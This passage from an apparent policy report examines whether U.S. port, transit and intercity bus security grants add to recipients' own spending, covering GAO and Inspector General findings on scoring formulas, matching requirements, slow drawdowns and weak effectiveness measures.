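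A profitable firm that received a grant without a match would probably add less protection than these cities did, because it can already hire every guard who saves it more than the guard costs. Many of the cities in the 2009 round were short of money, and Mello found that extra police had the largest effect on crime where unemployment had risen most.

### What a supplanting audit misses

The COPS rule against supplanting required grant-funded officers to be additional to those a city would have employed without the money. An auditor can't observe how many officers the city would have employed without the grant, so they have to infer it from budgets and staff records.

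Suppose two cities each have 100 officers and win grants for five more. The first city would have hired five anyway, but left them out of its budget because it expected the grant. It ends up with 105 officers, and the auditor finds no cut even though the grant added nobody. The second city was about to lay off ten officers because tax revenue was falling. The grant saves five of those jobs, so the city ends up with 95 officers. The auditor sees a smaller force and asks for an explanation, even though the force would have been smaller still without the grant.

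The second case resembles what happened after 2009. In Mello's data, police numbers per resident rose only slightly in high-scoring cities but fell sharply in low-scoring ones. Much of the benefit came from preventing cuts, which an auditor looking only at the winners' budgets could easily miss.

A counterfactual estimate uses the cuts made by losing applicants to estimate what the winners would have cut without the grant. It cannot show which city broke the rule, so auditors still have a role in catching individual abuses. Private companies are harder to audit because they have no public record of what they had planned to buy.

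### Why grant money sticks in public budgets

Economists have also studied general grants from one government to another for decades. When residents' incomes rise by $100, most state governments spend about $5 to $10 of the increase. In theory, an unconditional $100 grant should raise state spending by the same amount, because the state could pass the rest to residents through lower taxes. *The Flypaper Effect* (Hines and Thaler, 1995) reviewed studies in which spending rose much more, in some cases by nearly the full $100. Economists call this the flypaper effect because the money sticks where it lands.

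*The Stimulative Effects of Intergovernmental Grants* attributes it to politics, because officials find it easier to avoid cutting taxes when a grant arrives than to raise taxes when residents become richer. The paper also reports that matching grants increase spending more per dollar than grants without a match, as the model of a firm in the previous section would predict.

Even with the flypaper effect, a grant may add less than its full value. If a $100 grant raises spending by $60, the increase is far more than theory predicts, but the other $40 has still replaced the state's own money. Some of the evidence may also exaggerate the effect. *The flypaper effect unstuck*, a study of federal highway aid, argues that places whose residents want more roads also tend to win more road money. A researcher could then credit the grant with roads that the state would have built anyway.

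Grant money does not always increase total spending. *Do In Kind Grants Stick* (2019) cites a study of New Hampshire's 1999 school finance reform, in which local taxes fell by 90 cents for each dollar of grants. Voters understood the reform and had direct control over local budgets. A company's owners may have similar control, and they can take the savings as profit. But Hines and Thaler reviewed evidence of a flypaper effect inside firms, meaning that money tends to be spent where it first arrives, so a security department that wins a grant may keep some of it.

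Goods can be harder to divert than cash. *Flypaper or Attractive Recycling?* examined surplus military equipment that the federal government gave to local police. It found no crowding out and some sign that recipients spent more of their own money, but it warned that weak local oversight could reduce the value of the equipment. Similarly, giving a private company secret intelligence warnings might add more protection than giving it ordinary guards, because the company can hire guards itself but cannot buy the warnings.

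### What happens when the recipient is a company

Research grants provide evidence of how public money affects companies. Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, used the Energy Department's rankings of small firms that applied for research grants to estimate the grants' effects. Winning an early grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital, and the effects were stronger for firms that had trouble raising money. An earlier version of the paper, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014), reported that the chance of raising venture capital rose from 10 to 19 percent.

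In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, an NBER summary of her research, Howell reported that early awards of about $150,000 had strong effects, while second-stage awards of $1 million had almost none. Nearly 40 percent of early winners never applied for the second stage, and many of these had already raised venture capital. Among larger firms that won many awards, the grants seemed to crowd out private investment.

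These results support helping small companies that cannot finance their own security, but they don't support using venture capital to measure a grant's success. Investors may pay for a promising new battery after a grant has helped prove that it works, but they have less reason to pay for a fence that mainly protects a company's neighbors.

Evidence on big companies is less encouraging. In *Some Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy*, Criscuolo, Martin and colleagues (2019) studied British investment subsidies using changes in European rules on which areas were eligible. Raising the maximum subsidy by 10 percentage points increased manufacturing employment by 10 percent, but only at small firms. Large firms took the money without increasing their activity, even though applicants had to pay 65 percent of the cost and show in advance how the project would create jobs (What Works Growth).

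Research subsidies also often have more effect on smaller firms. The Czech economics think tank IDEA (2023) found that they raised research spending at small and medium-sized firms but not at large ones. *How effective are R&D tax incentives?*, by Appelt, Bajgar and colleagues, found that tax incentives in 19 countries had much less effect on large and research-intensive firms. There are exceptions, such as some Italian subsidies that worked better for larger firms. Bronzini and Iachini's *Are Incentives for R&D Effective?* (2014) compared firms on either side of a funding cutoff in northern Italy and found no significant increase in investment overall, but the results varied widely between firms.

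When the recipient is a large, profitable company, these studies count most against grants for protection it already has a commercial reason to buy, such as ordinary network security. They are less relevant to defenses that benefit almost only outsiders, because even a rich company would rarely pay for those alone.

### The thin evidence on homeland security grants

Research on homeland security grants has mostly concerned state and local governments. The *2018 Homeland Security Grant ROI Report*, based on a survey of 40 states and 19 urban areas, claimed a median "return" of $1.70 for each dollar from two federal grants. This figure compares state spending with grant money, so it does not show what the grants caused. A state that would have spent the same amount without a grant would report the same return.

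The Heritage Foundation noted that state spending on homeland security had stayed almost flat as a share of total appropriations while federal spending rose sharply, and suggested that grants might be replacing state money. But a flat share could also mean that states kept up their own spending and the federal money added to it.

The Daily Signal criticized an official assessment of grants to high-risk cities for having no control group and not being independent. It acknowledged that a proper comparison would be hard, partly because the same places receive several homeland security grants. *Estimating the Fiscal Impacts of the Homeland Security Grants*, a thesis at George Washington University, went further by following public safety spending over time, but it too dealt with state and local governments. Neither work isolates the effect of a security or cybersecurity grant on a private company's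 own spending.

The port program's project scores already supply some of the data for such a study. Because scores alone do not determine the awards, the cutoff would be less sharp than in the police program, and evaluators might have to combine several years of awards. They would also need the security budgets of companies whose applications failed. Before announcing awards, DHS could ask every private applicant to agree to report its security spending for the next few years.

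## The Port Security Grant Program

Congress created the port grants in January 2002, four months after the September 11 attacks, when it gave the new Transportation Security Administration (TSA) $93 million to distribute among critical national seaports. Recipients could spend the money on security assessments and improvements such as fences, and did not have to contribute any of their own. Lawmakers intended it to fund security work that ports were not yet doing, not to replace what ports and federal agencies already spent, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Port Security Grant Program* (2005).

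The Maritime Transportation Security Act of November 2002 complicated that aim. Under the act, the Coast Guard required port facilities and ships to write security plans and start carrying them out by July 2004. It estimated that about 12,300 facilities and vessels would spend $7.3 billion over ten years to comply, a figure that GAO considered uncertain. The act also authorized grants to offset these costs. Grants therefore had competing purposes, to fund new security and to help pay for security that the law already required.

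Congress did not fund the act's own grant program until October 2005. Until then, TSA tried to serve both purposes with the money it had. It gave preference to regulated facilities and vessels in the third round of grants and limited the fourth round to them.

The act's terms now govern the program. Grants can pay for security staff, equipment, training, exercises and vulnerability assessments. The federal share of most equipment and infrastructure projects cannot exceed $1 million. Recipients owe no match when the projects under an award together cost $25,000 or less, or when the money pays to train police officers and firefighters to enforce security zones around ships and docks. The Secretary of Homeland Security can reduce the match for a worthwhile project that could not otherwise go ahead.

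Funding grew quickly in the program's first decade, as figures that GAO compiled in 2011 show.

| Fiscal year | Port grants ($ millions) |
|---|---|
| 2002 | 93 |
| 2003 | 244, including 75 from a program for high-risk cities |
| 2004 | 179 |
| 2005 | 141 |
| 2006 | 168 |
| 2007 | 311, including 110 in supplemental funds |
| 2008 | 389 |
| 2009 | 539, including 150 in economic stimulus funds |
| 2010 | 288 |
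| 2011 | 235 |

These amounts add up to $2.59 billion. GAO's total of $2.495 billion is lower by about the size of the first year's grants. Congress has continued to fund the program every year, but at a much lower level. GAO's *Port Security* (2025) puts awards for fiscal years 2018 to 2024 at $690 million, or just under $100 million a year. Congress provided $90 million for 2025, and DHS expected to distribute $95 million for 2026, less than a fifth of the 2009 peak.

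### How a port's risk becomes an award

FEMA scores each port area's risk by multiplying estimates of how likely an attack is (threat), how exposed the port is (vulnerability) and how much harm would follow (consequence). Until fiscal year 2011, FEMA treated every port as equally vulnerable. It then began to count ferry passengers, cruise passengers, arriving foreign ships, the volume of hazardous material passing through the port and the number of people living nearby.

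In 2011 GAO objected that these figures measure how busy a port is, not how well it is protected. A port could install cameras on every ferry without changing its vulnerability score, which would fall only if fewer people took the ferry. Another part of the formula used Coast Guard assessments of individual sites and could reflect some improvements, but not those that protect many sites at once. The same ports would therefore tend to stay at the top of the list however much grant money they spent on security. FEMA agreed that past investments mattered but said it would be hard to collect and check the data for every port. The formula GAO described in 2025 gives every port area a baseline vulnerability of 40 percent and still counts foreign ship arrivals.

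The Coast Guard's local reviewers score each project separately. National goals, such as cybersecurity and training, make up 60 percent of the score. The other 40 percent depends on how well the project addresses the three attacks or accidents that local officials fear most. A project that benefits the whole port gains 10 percent, and the national panel adds its 20 percent bonus for national priorities. The result is an effectiveness score of up to 100, which FEMA then multiplies by the port area's risk score, which runs from 1 to 100.

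Because a project's effectiveness score is multiplied by its port area's risk score, location greatly affects its ranking. A project with a perfect effectiveness score of 100 gets only 100 points in an area with a risk score of 1, while a project with an effectiveness score of 10 gets 500 points in an area with a risk score of 50. In fiscal year 2024, 79 of the 131 port areas had risk scores so low that even a perfect project could not have won funding on its ranking.

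A good reason to favor dangerous places is that a modest improvement beside a crowded cruise terminal may prevent more harm than an excellent one at a quiet river dock. But multiplying the two scores measures this benefit only if the effectiveness score reflects how much risk a project removes, and more than half of that score depends on how well the project fits national goals.

FEMA spreads the money beyond the riskiest ports in two ways. It caps the total for each of the riskiest port areas, at $16.5 million for New York and New Jersey in 2024, and passes over further projects there once the area reaches its cap. Since 2021 it has also set aside 5 percent of the money for highly effective projects in lower-risk ports. The number of port areas with a grant rose from 45 to 73 that year. Because Los Angeles and Long Beach reached their cap in 2024, a project there needed an effectiveness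 score of at least 26, while a score of 7 was enough in New Orleans and San Francisco, which did not reach theirs.

GAO found that FEMA had never tested whether the 20 percent scoring bonus for priority projects worked. FEMA introduced the bonus at 10 percent in 2019 and doubled it in 2020. It hoped to direct half of the money to cybersecurity that year, but only 12 percent went there. Between 2021 and 2024, the share of money going to projects with the bonus ranged from 16 to 42 percent. Officials told GAO there was a general upward trend, but FEMA had added a second priority in 2022 and tightened the definition of a priority project in 2023, so the figures for different years are not comparable. The bonus also probably has a limited effect, because it only raises a score of 50 to 60. That may lift a project above others with similar scores, but a project at a port with twice the risk still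 has a large advantage.

Federal rules require an agency to publish all of its selection criteria and their weights. In its 2024 notice to applicants, FEMA left out the 60–40 split, the multiplication by risk and the 5 percent set-aside. It also did not disclose that it may try several versions of the caps and choose the one that best suits its goals. Officials told GAO that they had not known about the rule on criteria and weights. Port officials in four places said the awards sometimes surprised them because projects that ranked highly in the local review did not win.

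GAO recommended that FEMA publish the criteria and weights, publish the other selection factors, and test whether each step of the scoring serves the program's goals. DHS agreed to all three recommendations in 2025 and listed actions it had taken or planned. Its fiscal year 2026 notice gives the points scale and the percentage bonuses, and DHS has kept the 20 percent bonus.

### Weak projects among the winners

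The quality of the winning projects has been in doubt since the program's early years. In the second and third rounds, a national board of TSA, Coast Guard and Maritime Administration staff rated projects from 1 to 5 on six criteria, so a project that was satisfactory on all six scored 18. The DHS Office of Inspector General found that 258 of the 811 winning projects it examined had scored below 18, and that these received $67 million. The share of winning projects below 18 rose from 8 percent in the second round to 52 percent in the third.

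One grant recipient got more than $180,000 for lighting at a remote facility that fewer than 20 ships visited each year. The board had ranked the project 449th out of 452. Program officials did not dispute that they had moved some projects into the top category only because money was left and they were under pressure to spend it. A separate DHS program for high-risk cities then spent $75 million on 86 port projects from the unfunded applications. The board had already judged that 82 of the 86 did not merit funding.

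A low score was not always a reliable sign of a bad project. Local reviewers ranked a project to install gates, fences and cameras at a site next to a sulfuric acid plant as the second most important in their port. The national board rated it unsatisfactory on five of the six criteria but still gave it more than $250,000. The board recorded no reasons for the ratings or the award, so nobody could later tell which group had been right.

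For the fifth round, in 2005, DHS limited applications to the 66 riskiest ports, divided them into four tiers and gave most weight to stopping three kinds of bomb attack. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Follow Up Review of the Port Security Grant Program* (2006) calls these changes major improvements. Even so, 20 of the 132 winning projects had scored zero on the bomb criterion, and they received $29.3 million, more than a fifth of the money.

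The scoring formula helps to explain how they won. Reviewers could give 20 points for protection against bombs and 5 points for each of three other criteria, including cost-effectiveness. DHS doubled the bomb points but multiplied the others by four:

preliminary score = 2 × bomb criterion + 4 × (sum of the other three criteria)

Countering bombs, the most important criterion, was therefore worth at most 40 of 100 points, and a project that did nothing about them could still earn 60. Further adjustments favored projects in riskier ports. DHS also skipped projects that cost more than the money left in their tier and funded cheaper ones further down the list. In one case it spent $3,110 on portable generators for a lighting system it had declined to fund.

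The DHS Office of Inspector General suggested a minimum project score in 2005 and recommended one again in 2006. DHS replied that a lower-scoring project in a high-risk port might still reduce risk more than a higher-scoring one elsewhere. The Inspector General answered that the formula already gave credit for the port's risk. FEMA considered a minimum again in 2021 but left the scoring unchanged because it found that a minimum would take money from some riskier ports. As a result, projects scoring 7 out of 100 could still win grants in 2024.

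### Grants to companies that could have paid

In the early rounds, many private companies won grants for basic measures that staff at the DHS Office of Inspector General considered a normal cost of doing business. Some of the companies could easily have paid for them themselves. The office asked for a clear policy and suggested an income test or a cost-benefit analysis if the grants continued.

DHS excluded Fortune 500 companies from the fourth round, and awards to private companies fell to $6.3 million, the lowest of any round up to then. DHS readmitted them in the fifth round but required private applicants to pay half the cost in cash, and private awards rose to $8.2 million. One Fortune 500 company received almost $1 million for fences and surveillance at a refinery and matched it with its own money. The company had recently reported a quarterly profit of more than $1.2 billion.

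The match shows that the company was willing to pay half the price, but not whether it would have paid the full price without the grant. If it would have, the grant added nothing. DHS did not ask applicants for the information needed to determine this.

In 2006, the DHS Office of Inspector General recommended that private applicants show how a grant would enhance their own security investments. DHS instead offered to have every applicant describe the effect of completing the project or not. The office left the recommendation unresolved because the offer did not make clear whether companies would face closer scrutiny or how DHS would consider what they already spent.

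This exchange bears on the 2005 review's claim that the program had "generated additional investments". The DHS Office of Inspector General did not say how large these investments were when it summarized its findings. It had interviewed officials and port users, visited ports in four states and studied the award data. These methods can identify recipients who also spent their own money, but not what they would have spent without a grant. Applicants in those rounds did not have to provide matching funds, but the board considered cost sharing when it judged cost-effectiveness. Applicants therefore had a reason to mention their own spending, including any they had already planned.

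Private companies now receive a small share of awards. Between 2018 and 2024, local public bodies received 65 percent, state bodies 23 percent, and companies and nonprofits together 12 percent. If the grants now replace money that recipients would have spent anyway, they therefore mostly replace city and state money.

### Why the money moved slowly

By September 2004, recipients had spent only $107 million of the $515 million awarded in the first three rounds. Many were not ready to start their projects, and DHS had too few staff to follow their progress. The unspent balance from these rounds fell considerably over the next year or so, but recipients had still not drawn any money for 52 projects from the second and third rounds, worth $49.5 million.

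The backlog returned when Congress increased the budget. By September 2011, recipients had drawn down only about a quarter of the awards for fiscal years 2006 to 2010. GAO found that another 52 percent was available to them. The remaining 24 percent, about $408 million, was unavailable because the port area had not chosen projects for it or FEMA had not finished its checks.

FEMA officials argued that the drawdown figure understated progress, since recipients claim the money only after spending their own and often pay contractors at the end of a job. This is a fair point about the first two groups, but it does not apply to the unavailable money, which recipients could not use to start work.

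One cause of the delay was a rule that, from August 2007, required the riskiest port areas to write a plan for the whole port before proposing projects. FEMA's timetable called for every plan to be final by May 2008, but only 3 of the 11 port areas GAO reviewed met that date. The Columbia-Snake River area, in the Pacific Northwest, did not have an approved plan until September 2009. The rule had a sensible aim, to fund shared systems such as compatible radios instead of fences around single facilities, but it held up two or more years of grants at once.

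Environmental review also delayed projects. Before 2008 the FEMA office in charge had no established process for reviewing this kind of project. Its analysts kept records in separate spreadsheets with so many missing dates that GAO could not calculate how long reviews took. The three-year grant period for a Houston radio project began in June 2009, but the city could not use the money until March 2011, when about 14 months were left. FEMA later hired more staff, set deadlines and exempted activities such as classroom training from detailed review. Some local grant managers noticed an improvement, though FEMA's data were too poor to confirm it.

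Applicants who could not afford the match faced a further wait. A waiver request went through 22 steps, ending with the Secretary. FEMA had said to expect a decision in about 30 days, but approvals took 126 days on average and in one case 268. Reviews above the grants office took up the last 52 days on average and never overturned one of its approvals. DHS had approved 22 of 31 requests and denied one. For a small port, the delay was probably a bigger obstacle than the risk of refusal.

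### What owners did when the match disappeared

Congress waived the matching requirement for the 2009 stimulus grants and for fiscal years 2010 and 2011. These waivers provide the program's best evidence of how owners respond to the price of security. GAO compared the amounts that had been awarded to the riskiest port areas but not yet assigned to projects.

| Grant rounds | Match | Awarded | Share without a project by September 2011 |
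|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 supplemental, 2008 and 2009 | Required | $504.6 million | 21.8 percent |
| 2010 | Waived | $173.1 million | 3.5 percent |

Ports assigned the 2010 money to projects faster, even though they had had less time to use it. In one port area, applicants requested twice the available money in 2011, while more than $9 million from 2008 and 2009 remained unused.

An owner who had already decided to buy a fence would welcome an offer to pay three-quarters of the price. Owners who refused such an offer probably could not pay the remaining quarter or had not planned to buy the fence. Local grant managers reported that the recession had emptied budgets and that facilities that already met the legal requirements were reluctant to spend their own money on anything more.

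Many of the projects that owners proposed only when they were free were therefore probably new. But if they had the money, public owners that would not pay a quarter of the cost and companies that would not pay half must have expected little benefit for themselves. The projects may still have been worthwhile if they protected other people.

GAO defended the match, arguing that it ensures federal money supplements the recipient's spending. That seems too strong, because an owner that has already budgeted for a project can pay the match from that budget and save the rest.

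The match also probably had a smaller effect on the total amount of security than the table suggests, because part of the difference reflects which rounds owners chose. Several rounds were open at the same time, and applicants could choose among them. Some moved a project from a year with a match to a year without one, or waited to see whether Congress would waive the match again.

### What ports have bought since 2018

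Boats, cameras and cybersecurity took 59 percent of the money between 2021 and 2024, according to GAO.

| Purchase, fiscal years 2021–2024 | Projects | Federal money |
|---|---|---|
| Response vessels | 306 | $88.2 million |
| Surveillance cameras | 321 | $76.1 million |
| Cybersecurity | 197 | $64.0 million |
| Everything else, such as radios, fences and training | 714 | $161.7 million |

The vessels include patrol boats and fireboats. Officials in four places told GAO that one agency's boat also helped agencies that had none. Boats are also useful in ordinary emergencies, so a city that wants a fireboat for those has a reason to buy it with a security grant.

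Eleven of the cybersecurity projects, all from 2023 and 2024, concerned the cranes that unload container ships. One Chinese company had built about 209 of the container cranes at American ports, and federal agencies were warning about hackers linked to the Chinese state. When Coast Guard teams examined Chinese-made cranes at seven ports in 2024, they found weak passwords and outdated software but no sign of an active intrusion.

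Between 2018 and 2024, 82 port areas received grants, and eight of them received 56 percent of the money. New York and New Jersey received the most, $128.7 million, followed by Los Angeles and Long Beach with $60.7 million and Houston and Galveston with $47.2 million. About 50 port areas, with lower risk scores, received nothing.

Only about 9 percent of the grant money from 2021 to 2024 went to maintaining what ports already had. Officials at one port described a grant-funded fireboat that was nearly worn out after about 15 years in salt water. They doubted they could replace it with another grant, because boats now cost more and the program has less money. Without another grant, the city would have to replace the boat itself or lose the protection it provides.

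### Whether the ports are safer

FEMA can list what the grants have paid for, but it has struggled to measure their effect. In 2006 the DHS Office of Inspector General wrote that the grants had raised preparedness but that DHS did not seem to know how much they had reduced risk. In 2010 a FEMA task force proposed 11 measures of effectiveness and had baseline data for two of them. As of November 2011 FEMA had implemented none of the 11, although it had adopted eight administrative measures, such as how quickly it released funds.

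That year, DHS agreed with GAO that it needed a timetable for measuring the program's effectiveness. Fourteen years later, FEMA was still introducing a tool to do this, the Port Risk Assessment Methodology. Port officials are to record their facilities, threats and defenses, and update this information each year. The yearly updates could show whether a port's risk falls after a grant, which the old vulnerability formula could not do. They would not by themselves show whether the port would have made the same improvement with its own money.

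According to GAO's 2025 review, 91 percent of the money went to projects that reviewers expected to reduce one of a port's three main threats moderately or significantly. This figure is a forecast, because the reviewers made that judgment from the applications, before anyone had bought the equipment.

Port officials offered more direct evidence. One had documented fewer attempted intrusions after a grant paid for a barrier. At another port, grant-funded cameras and boats helped catch a person who had dropped several pipe bombs from a bridge onto vessels. Officials at four ports said the Coast Guard's risk tool showed lower risk after certain projects. These cases make it plausible that some grants improved security. But GAO interviewed people, including grant recipients, connected with only nine local security committees, and warned that their views might not represent other ports. The evidence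 on the barrier is also only a before-and-after comparison at one site.

The grants paid for boats, cameras and software, but none of the reviews estimated how much of this the owners would have bought with their own money.

Ports say they need far more than the program provides. In fiscal year 2024, FEMA funded 326 projects but lacked the money for another 297 that it and the Coast Guard considered qualified. Port officials told GAO that this is the only grant dedicated to port security and that equipment prices have risen while the program's budget has stayed flat or shrunk. The Coast Guard's early estimate partly supports them. It expected compliance to cost $7.3 billion over a decade, and the first ten years of grants came to about a third of that.

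However, a long queue for a grant is weak evidence of unmet need, because owners will apply for help with projects they can afford as readily as for ones they cannot. It would be more informative to know what happened to the 297 unfunded projects. If the owners paid for most of them anyway, a larger budget would mainly save them money. If most of the projects were abandoned, the ports are right that more federal money would buy more security.

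## Transit and intercity bus security grants

A subway has to admit anyone with a ticket, so it can't keep strangers out with a fence and a gate as a port can. GAO's *Transit Security Grant Program* (2009) lists many entrances and few barriers among the reasons that transit systems are hard to protect. The Transit Security Grant Program therefore pays for patrols, dogs that detect explosives and training for drivers and station staff, as well as for cameras and stronger tunnels. Patrols and dogs are running costs, so they provide protection only while funding continues.

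Transit agencies have little spare money to take over these costs. Fares cover about 40 percent of an average system's operating costs, and most of the rest comes from taxpayers. If a grant replaces an agency's own security spending, the savings usually go to a public budget, whereas at a private port terminal they go to the owners. In a 2004 survey by the industry's trade association, agencies reported more than $6 billion in security needs, about six times what DHS provided between 2003 and 2008. The agencies had good reason to give a high figure.

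### Who receives the money

DHS first paid for transit security in 2003, through its grants to high-risk cities, and has run a separate transit program since fiscal year 2005.

| Fiscal year | Grants for city rail and bus systems ($ millions) |
|---|---|
| 2003 | 65 |
| 2004 | 50 |
| 2005 | 150, including freight and intercity rail |
| 2006 | 131 |
| 2007 | 251 |
| 2008 | 356 |
| 2009 | 348 planned, plus part of a 150 stimulus fund shared with freight rail |
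| 2025 | 84 |
| 2026 | 88 |

The figures up to 2009 come from GAO, and the 2025 figure comes from APTA Passenger Transport's *Department of Homeland Security Issues $83 Million TSGP NOFO* (2025). The 2025 round is a quarter the size of the 2008 round, even before adjusting for inflation.

In 2009 DHS divided 59 regions into two tiers by risk. The top tier was New York, Washington, Chicago, Boston, Philadelphia, Atlanta, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. For rail systems, 20 percent of the risk score came from a classified estimate of the terrorist threat, 40 percent from the number of passenger trips, and 40 percent from the length of underground track and the presence of underwater structures. Each top-tier region had a target sum in proportion to its risk, and its agencies negotiated with TSA over how to spend it. Agencies in the other 51 regions competed for money project by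 project. The top tier received almost 90 percent of the money in 2007 and 2008.

DHS's *Fiscal Year 2026 Transit Security Grant Program* (2026) names 25 transit agencies and sets an amount for each. DHS chose them by ridership and by whether they serve cities that have received its grants for high-risk cities. New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority can claim $31.7 million, or 36 percent of the total, and the five largest allocations make up 69 percent. The smallest, for Dallas, is $396,051. If an agency does not apply, DHS divides that agency's share among those that do.

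A fixed allocation helps an agency plan, but gives it less reason to propose its best project, because no other agency can win the money with a better one. Evaluators also have no rejected applicants to compare with the recipients. They could compare transit patrols in cities that kept their grants with patrols in Pittsburgh, Cleveland, St. Louis and Phoenix, which were eligible regions in 2009 but have no agency on the 2026 list.

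To qualify in 2026, an agency needs a security plan based on an assessment from the past three years. The police who protect the system must approve the plan, and the agency must join a regional working group on transit security. The agency must use the money to address problems identified in the plan or assessment. The 2007 law that governs the program also limits the share of the grant that agencies can spend on operating costs.

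Unlike the port program, the transit program requires no match in 2026, and DHS gives no credit to an agency that offers one. DHS also doesn't require agencies to maintain their earlier security spending. Congress barred DHS from requiring a match for the 2008 and 2009 grants. Because the ban also covered a round already under way, some agencies had to revise their projects or budgets, which delayed the work.

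If a grant requires no match, an agency short of cash can still take part, but the grant is less likely to draw in local money. The grant's additionality ratio can exceed 1 only if the agency chooses to add its own money.

### What GAO found in 2009

GAO reviewed the grants for fiscal years 2006 to 2008. It examined the risk formula and financial records, and interviewed officials from 30 transit agencies that carried 75 percent of the country's transit passengers. GAO did not choose the agencies at random, so the officials' opinions may not represent those of other agencies.

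The risk formula treated every system as equally vulnerable, as the port formula did at the time. It already used ridership to estimate how many people an attack could harm. TSA officials argued that ridership also indicated how open a system was to attack, but counting it again would have added no information. DHS said it lacked comparable data on each system's defenses and promised to adjust the formula for 2010.

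DHS scored individual projects in 2008 with a second formula:

project score = (agency's risk score × project type) + project quality

Training, security plans, patrols and canine teams earned 4 points for project type. Protecting tunnels and busy shared stations earned 3, and barriers at control centers and bus yards earned 1. DHS multiplied these points by the agency's risk score, so at an agency with a risk score of 10, a canine team started with 40 points and a barrier at a bus yard with 10, before reviewers considered the quality of either project. DHS deliberately favored people over equipment after TSA inspections at 28 agencies found that poor staff training was a critical weakness.

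Many agencies disliked having DHS set their priorities. Of the 40 transit and state agencies GAO interviewed, 28 said the program left them too little room to pursue their own security needs. TSA made training the top priority in February 2007, a month after publishing that year's rules, and agencies had less than two weeks to decide whether to rewrite their applications. Chemical and biological detectors were eligible until 2007, ineligible in 2008 and eligible again in 2009. One transit official warned that the priorities encouraged agencies to buy technology that would go unused.

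Officials from one state complained that agencies struggled to win money for anything else once they had completed the top-priority work. Favoring top-priority work may have helped additionality by steering grants towards work that agencies had not yet done. But it also penalized agencies that had acted early with their own money, and gave others a reason to wait for a grant.

DHS was stricter about weak transit projects than it had been in the early port rounds, when officials funded poor projects to use up the budget. Agencies in the lower-risk regions requested $37 million in 2008, when $36 million was available, but DHS at first approved only $16.9 million. Some applicants had proposed cameras that nobody would monitor live. DHS explained the faults and let agencies reapply for another $6 million, and they submitted $9.1 million in eligible requests. DHS moved the remaining $13.7 million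 to the riskiest regions.

The money reached agencies slowly. By February 2009 they had spent $21 million of the $755 million awarded for 2006 to 2008, or 3 percent. Much of the money came from the most recent round, which partly explains the low figure. But agencies had spent only 6 percent of the 2006 awards, with a month left before the original deadline.

Transit agencies in the riskiest regions waited longest for approval to start their projects. In the main 2007 round, TSA and FEMA took an average of 9.2 months after the award to clear projects in those regions, compared with 1.8 months elsewhere. TSA believed its negotiations with the riskiest regions improved the projects, but they took months, and FEMA had a backlog of environmental reviews. In the 2006 round, the average wait in the riskiest regions had been 20.3 months. One agency won $4 million for a security response center but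 could not start until June 2008, which left it less than 10 months of a 30-month grant. FEMA extended the 2006 grants by a year.

GAO found that TSA and FEMA had no measures of whether the grants made passengers safer, and no plan for developing any. FEMA expected to count things such as canine teams. DHS accepted all seven of GAO's recommendations, including one to set a timetable for measuring results.

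DHS's measures for the 2026 round mostly count activity. Its targets, which it says can vary from case to case, include 1,000 trained security staff, 10 exercises, 25 physical improvements and 10,000 hours of extra patrols, equal to about five officers working full time for a year. The target of 100 fewer cybersecurity weaknesses comes closer to measuring protection, although an agency that looks harder will also find more weaknesses to fix.

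### Staff or equipment

The 2026 grants can pay for three kinds of team. A canine team has one dog and one handler, and the grants can pay to train them to find explosives but not drugs. An anti-terrorism team has two visible members, such as uniformed officers, and two who watch discreetly. A mobile screening team has at least two people and a machine for detecting explosives. Agencies can also claim overtime for counterterrorism patrols.

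Grant money can replace an agency's own spending on staff more easily than its spending on most equipment. An agency has to state how many officers will patrol, for how long and at what cost. DHS also wants a reason based on risk, such as a holiday or a major sporting event, but that is when an agency would be most likely to pay for extra officers anyway. Timesheets can prove that the officers worked, but not that they wouldn't have worked without the grant. Cities that won police-hiring grants added fewer officers than the grants funded, and transit agencies have similar opportunities to use grants in place of their own money.

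An auditor can check that a floodgate exists, and few agencies would buy one as part of their ordinary business. But an agency may want cameras to deter theft or to defend itself against injury claims, so a grant for cameras can replace planned spending as easily as a grant for patrols can.

Equipment usually provides longer protection than staff for the same money. Suppose, for illustration, that each member of a four-person team costs $150,000 a year. A $1.8 million grant would pay for the team for three years. If the agency instead spent the grant on a tunnel barrier that lasted 20 years and cost $30,000 a year to maintain, the barrier would cost $120,000 per year of protection, a fifth of the team's cost. But the barrier protects only one tunnel, while the team can go wherever the danger seems greatest. Unpredictable patrols may also deter attackers across the whole system, because attackers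 cannot tell which station is guarded.

An agency pays for a training course once, but the benefit shrinks as trained employees leave. If a tenth of them leave each year, about 59 percent remain after five years. Equipment often needs staff, as DHS recognized when it turned down cameras without live monitoring.

Staff grants make agencies most dependent on the next award. After three years, the agency in the example must find $600,000 a year or lose the team. If it pays for the team itself for another two years, $1.8 million of federal money will have led to $3 million of extra security spending, a ratio of 1.67. If it relies on new grants instead, the ratio stays at 1 and the federal government pays for the team indefinitely. A barrier also needs replacing eventually, but the agency has many years to save for it.

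DHS tries to limit this dependence by requiring agencies that want a team to submit a five-year plan for maintaining it after the grant ends. The plan helps show whether an agency has thought about the cost. But an agency has little reason to save its own money for the team if it expects another allocation next year, and it may be unable to save any if it is running a deficit.

The 2026 priorities also include work with little connection to transit. DHS's examples include staff to screen people in jails for immigration enforcement. Such a project could be entirely new spending without making any passenger safer, although the law still ties the grants to the transit agency's security plan or assessment.

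### Private bus companies

Private long-distance bus companies have a much smaller program of their own. DHS's *Fiscal Year 2026 Intercity Bus Security Grant Program* (2026) offers $1.9 million for an expected 18 awards, averaging about $106,000 each. The previous round offered $1.8 million, according to HigherGov's *Fiscal Year 2025 Intercity Bus Security Grant Program* (2025), and DHS approved 21 of the 28 applications.

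To qualify, a bus company must run scheduled services to a city on DHS's list of high-risk urban areas, or at least 50 charter trips a year to such cities. It also needs a recent vulnerability assessment and security plan. Past grants have bought cameras with live monitoring, fences and satellite tracking systems that can disable a bus remotely.

The company must pay half the cost in cash. If a $100,000 project ends up costing $120,000, the company pays the extra $20,000, but if the cost falls to $80,000, the federal share falls to $40,000. Routine operating costs do not count towards the company's half unless the grant creates a completely new capability. This stops a company from counting the wages of its existing guards as its contribution.

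A grant to one company can also put its competitors at a disadvantage. If two companies on the same route each buy a $100,000 camera system and only one wins a grant for half the cost, the winner saves $50,000, which it can keep or use to cut fares. If it sells 50,000 tickets a year, that is a dollar per ticket for one year. The program has only $1.9 million for the whole country, so it probably distorts competition very little, but it also cannot pay for much security.

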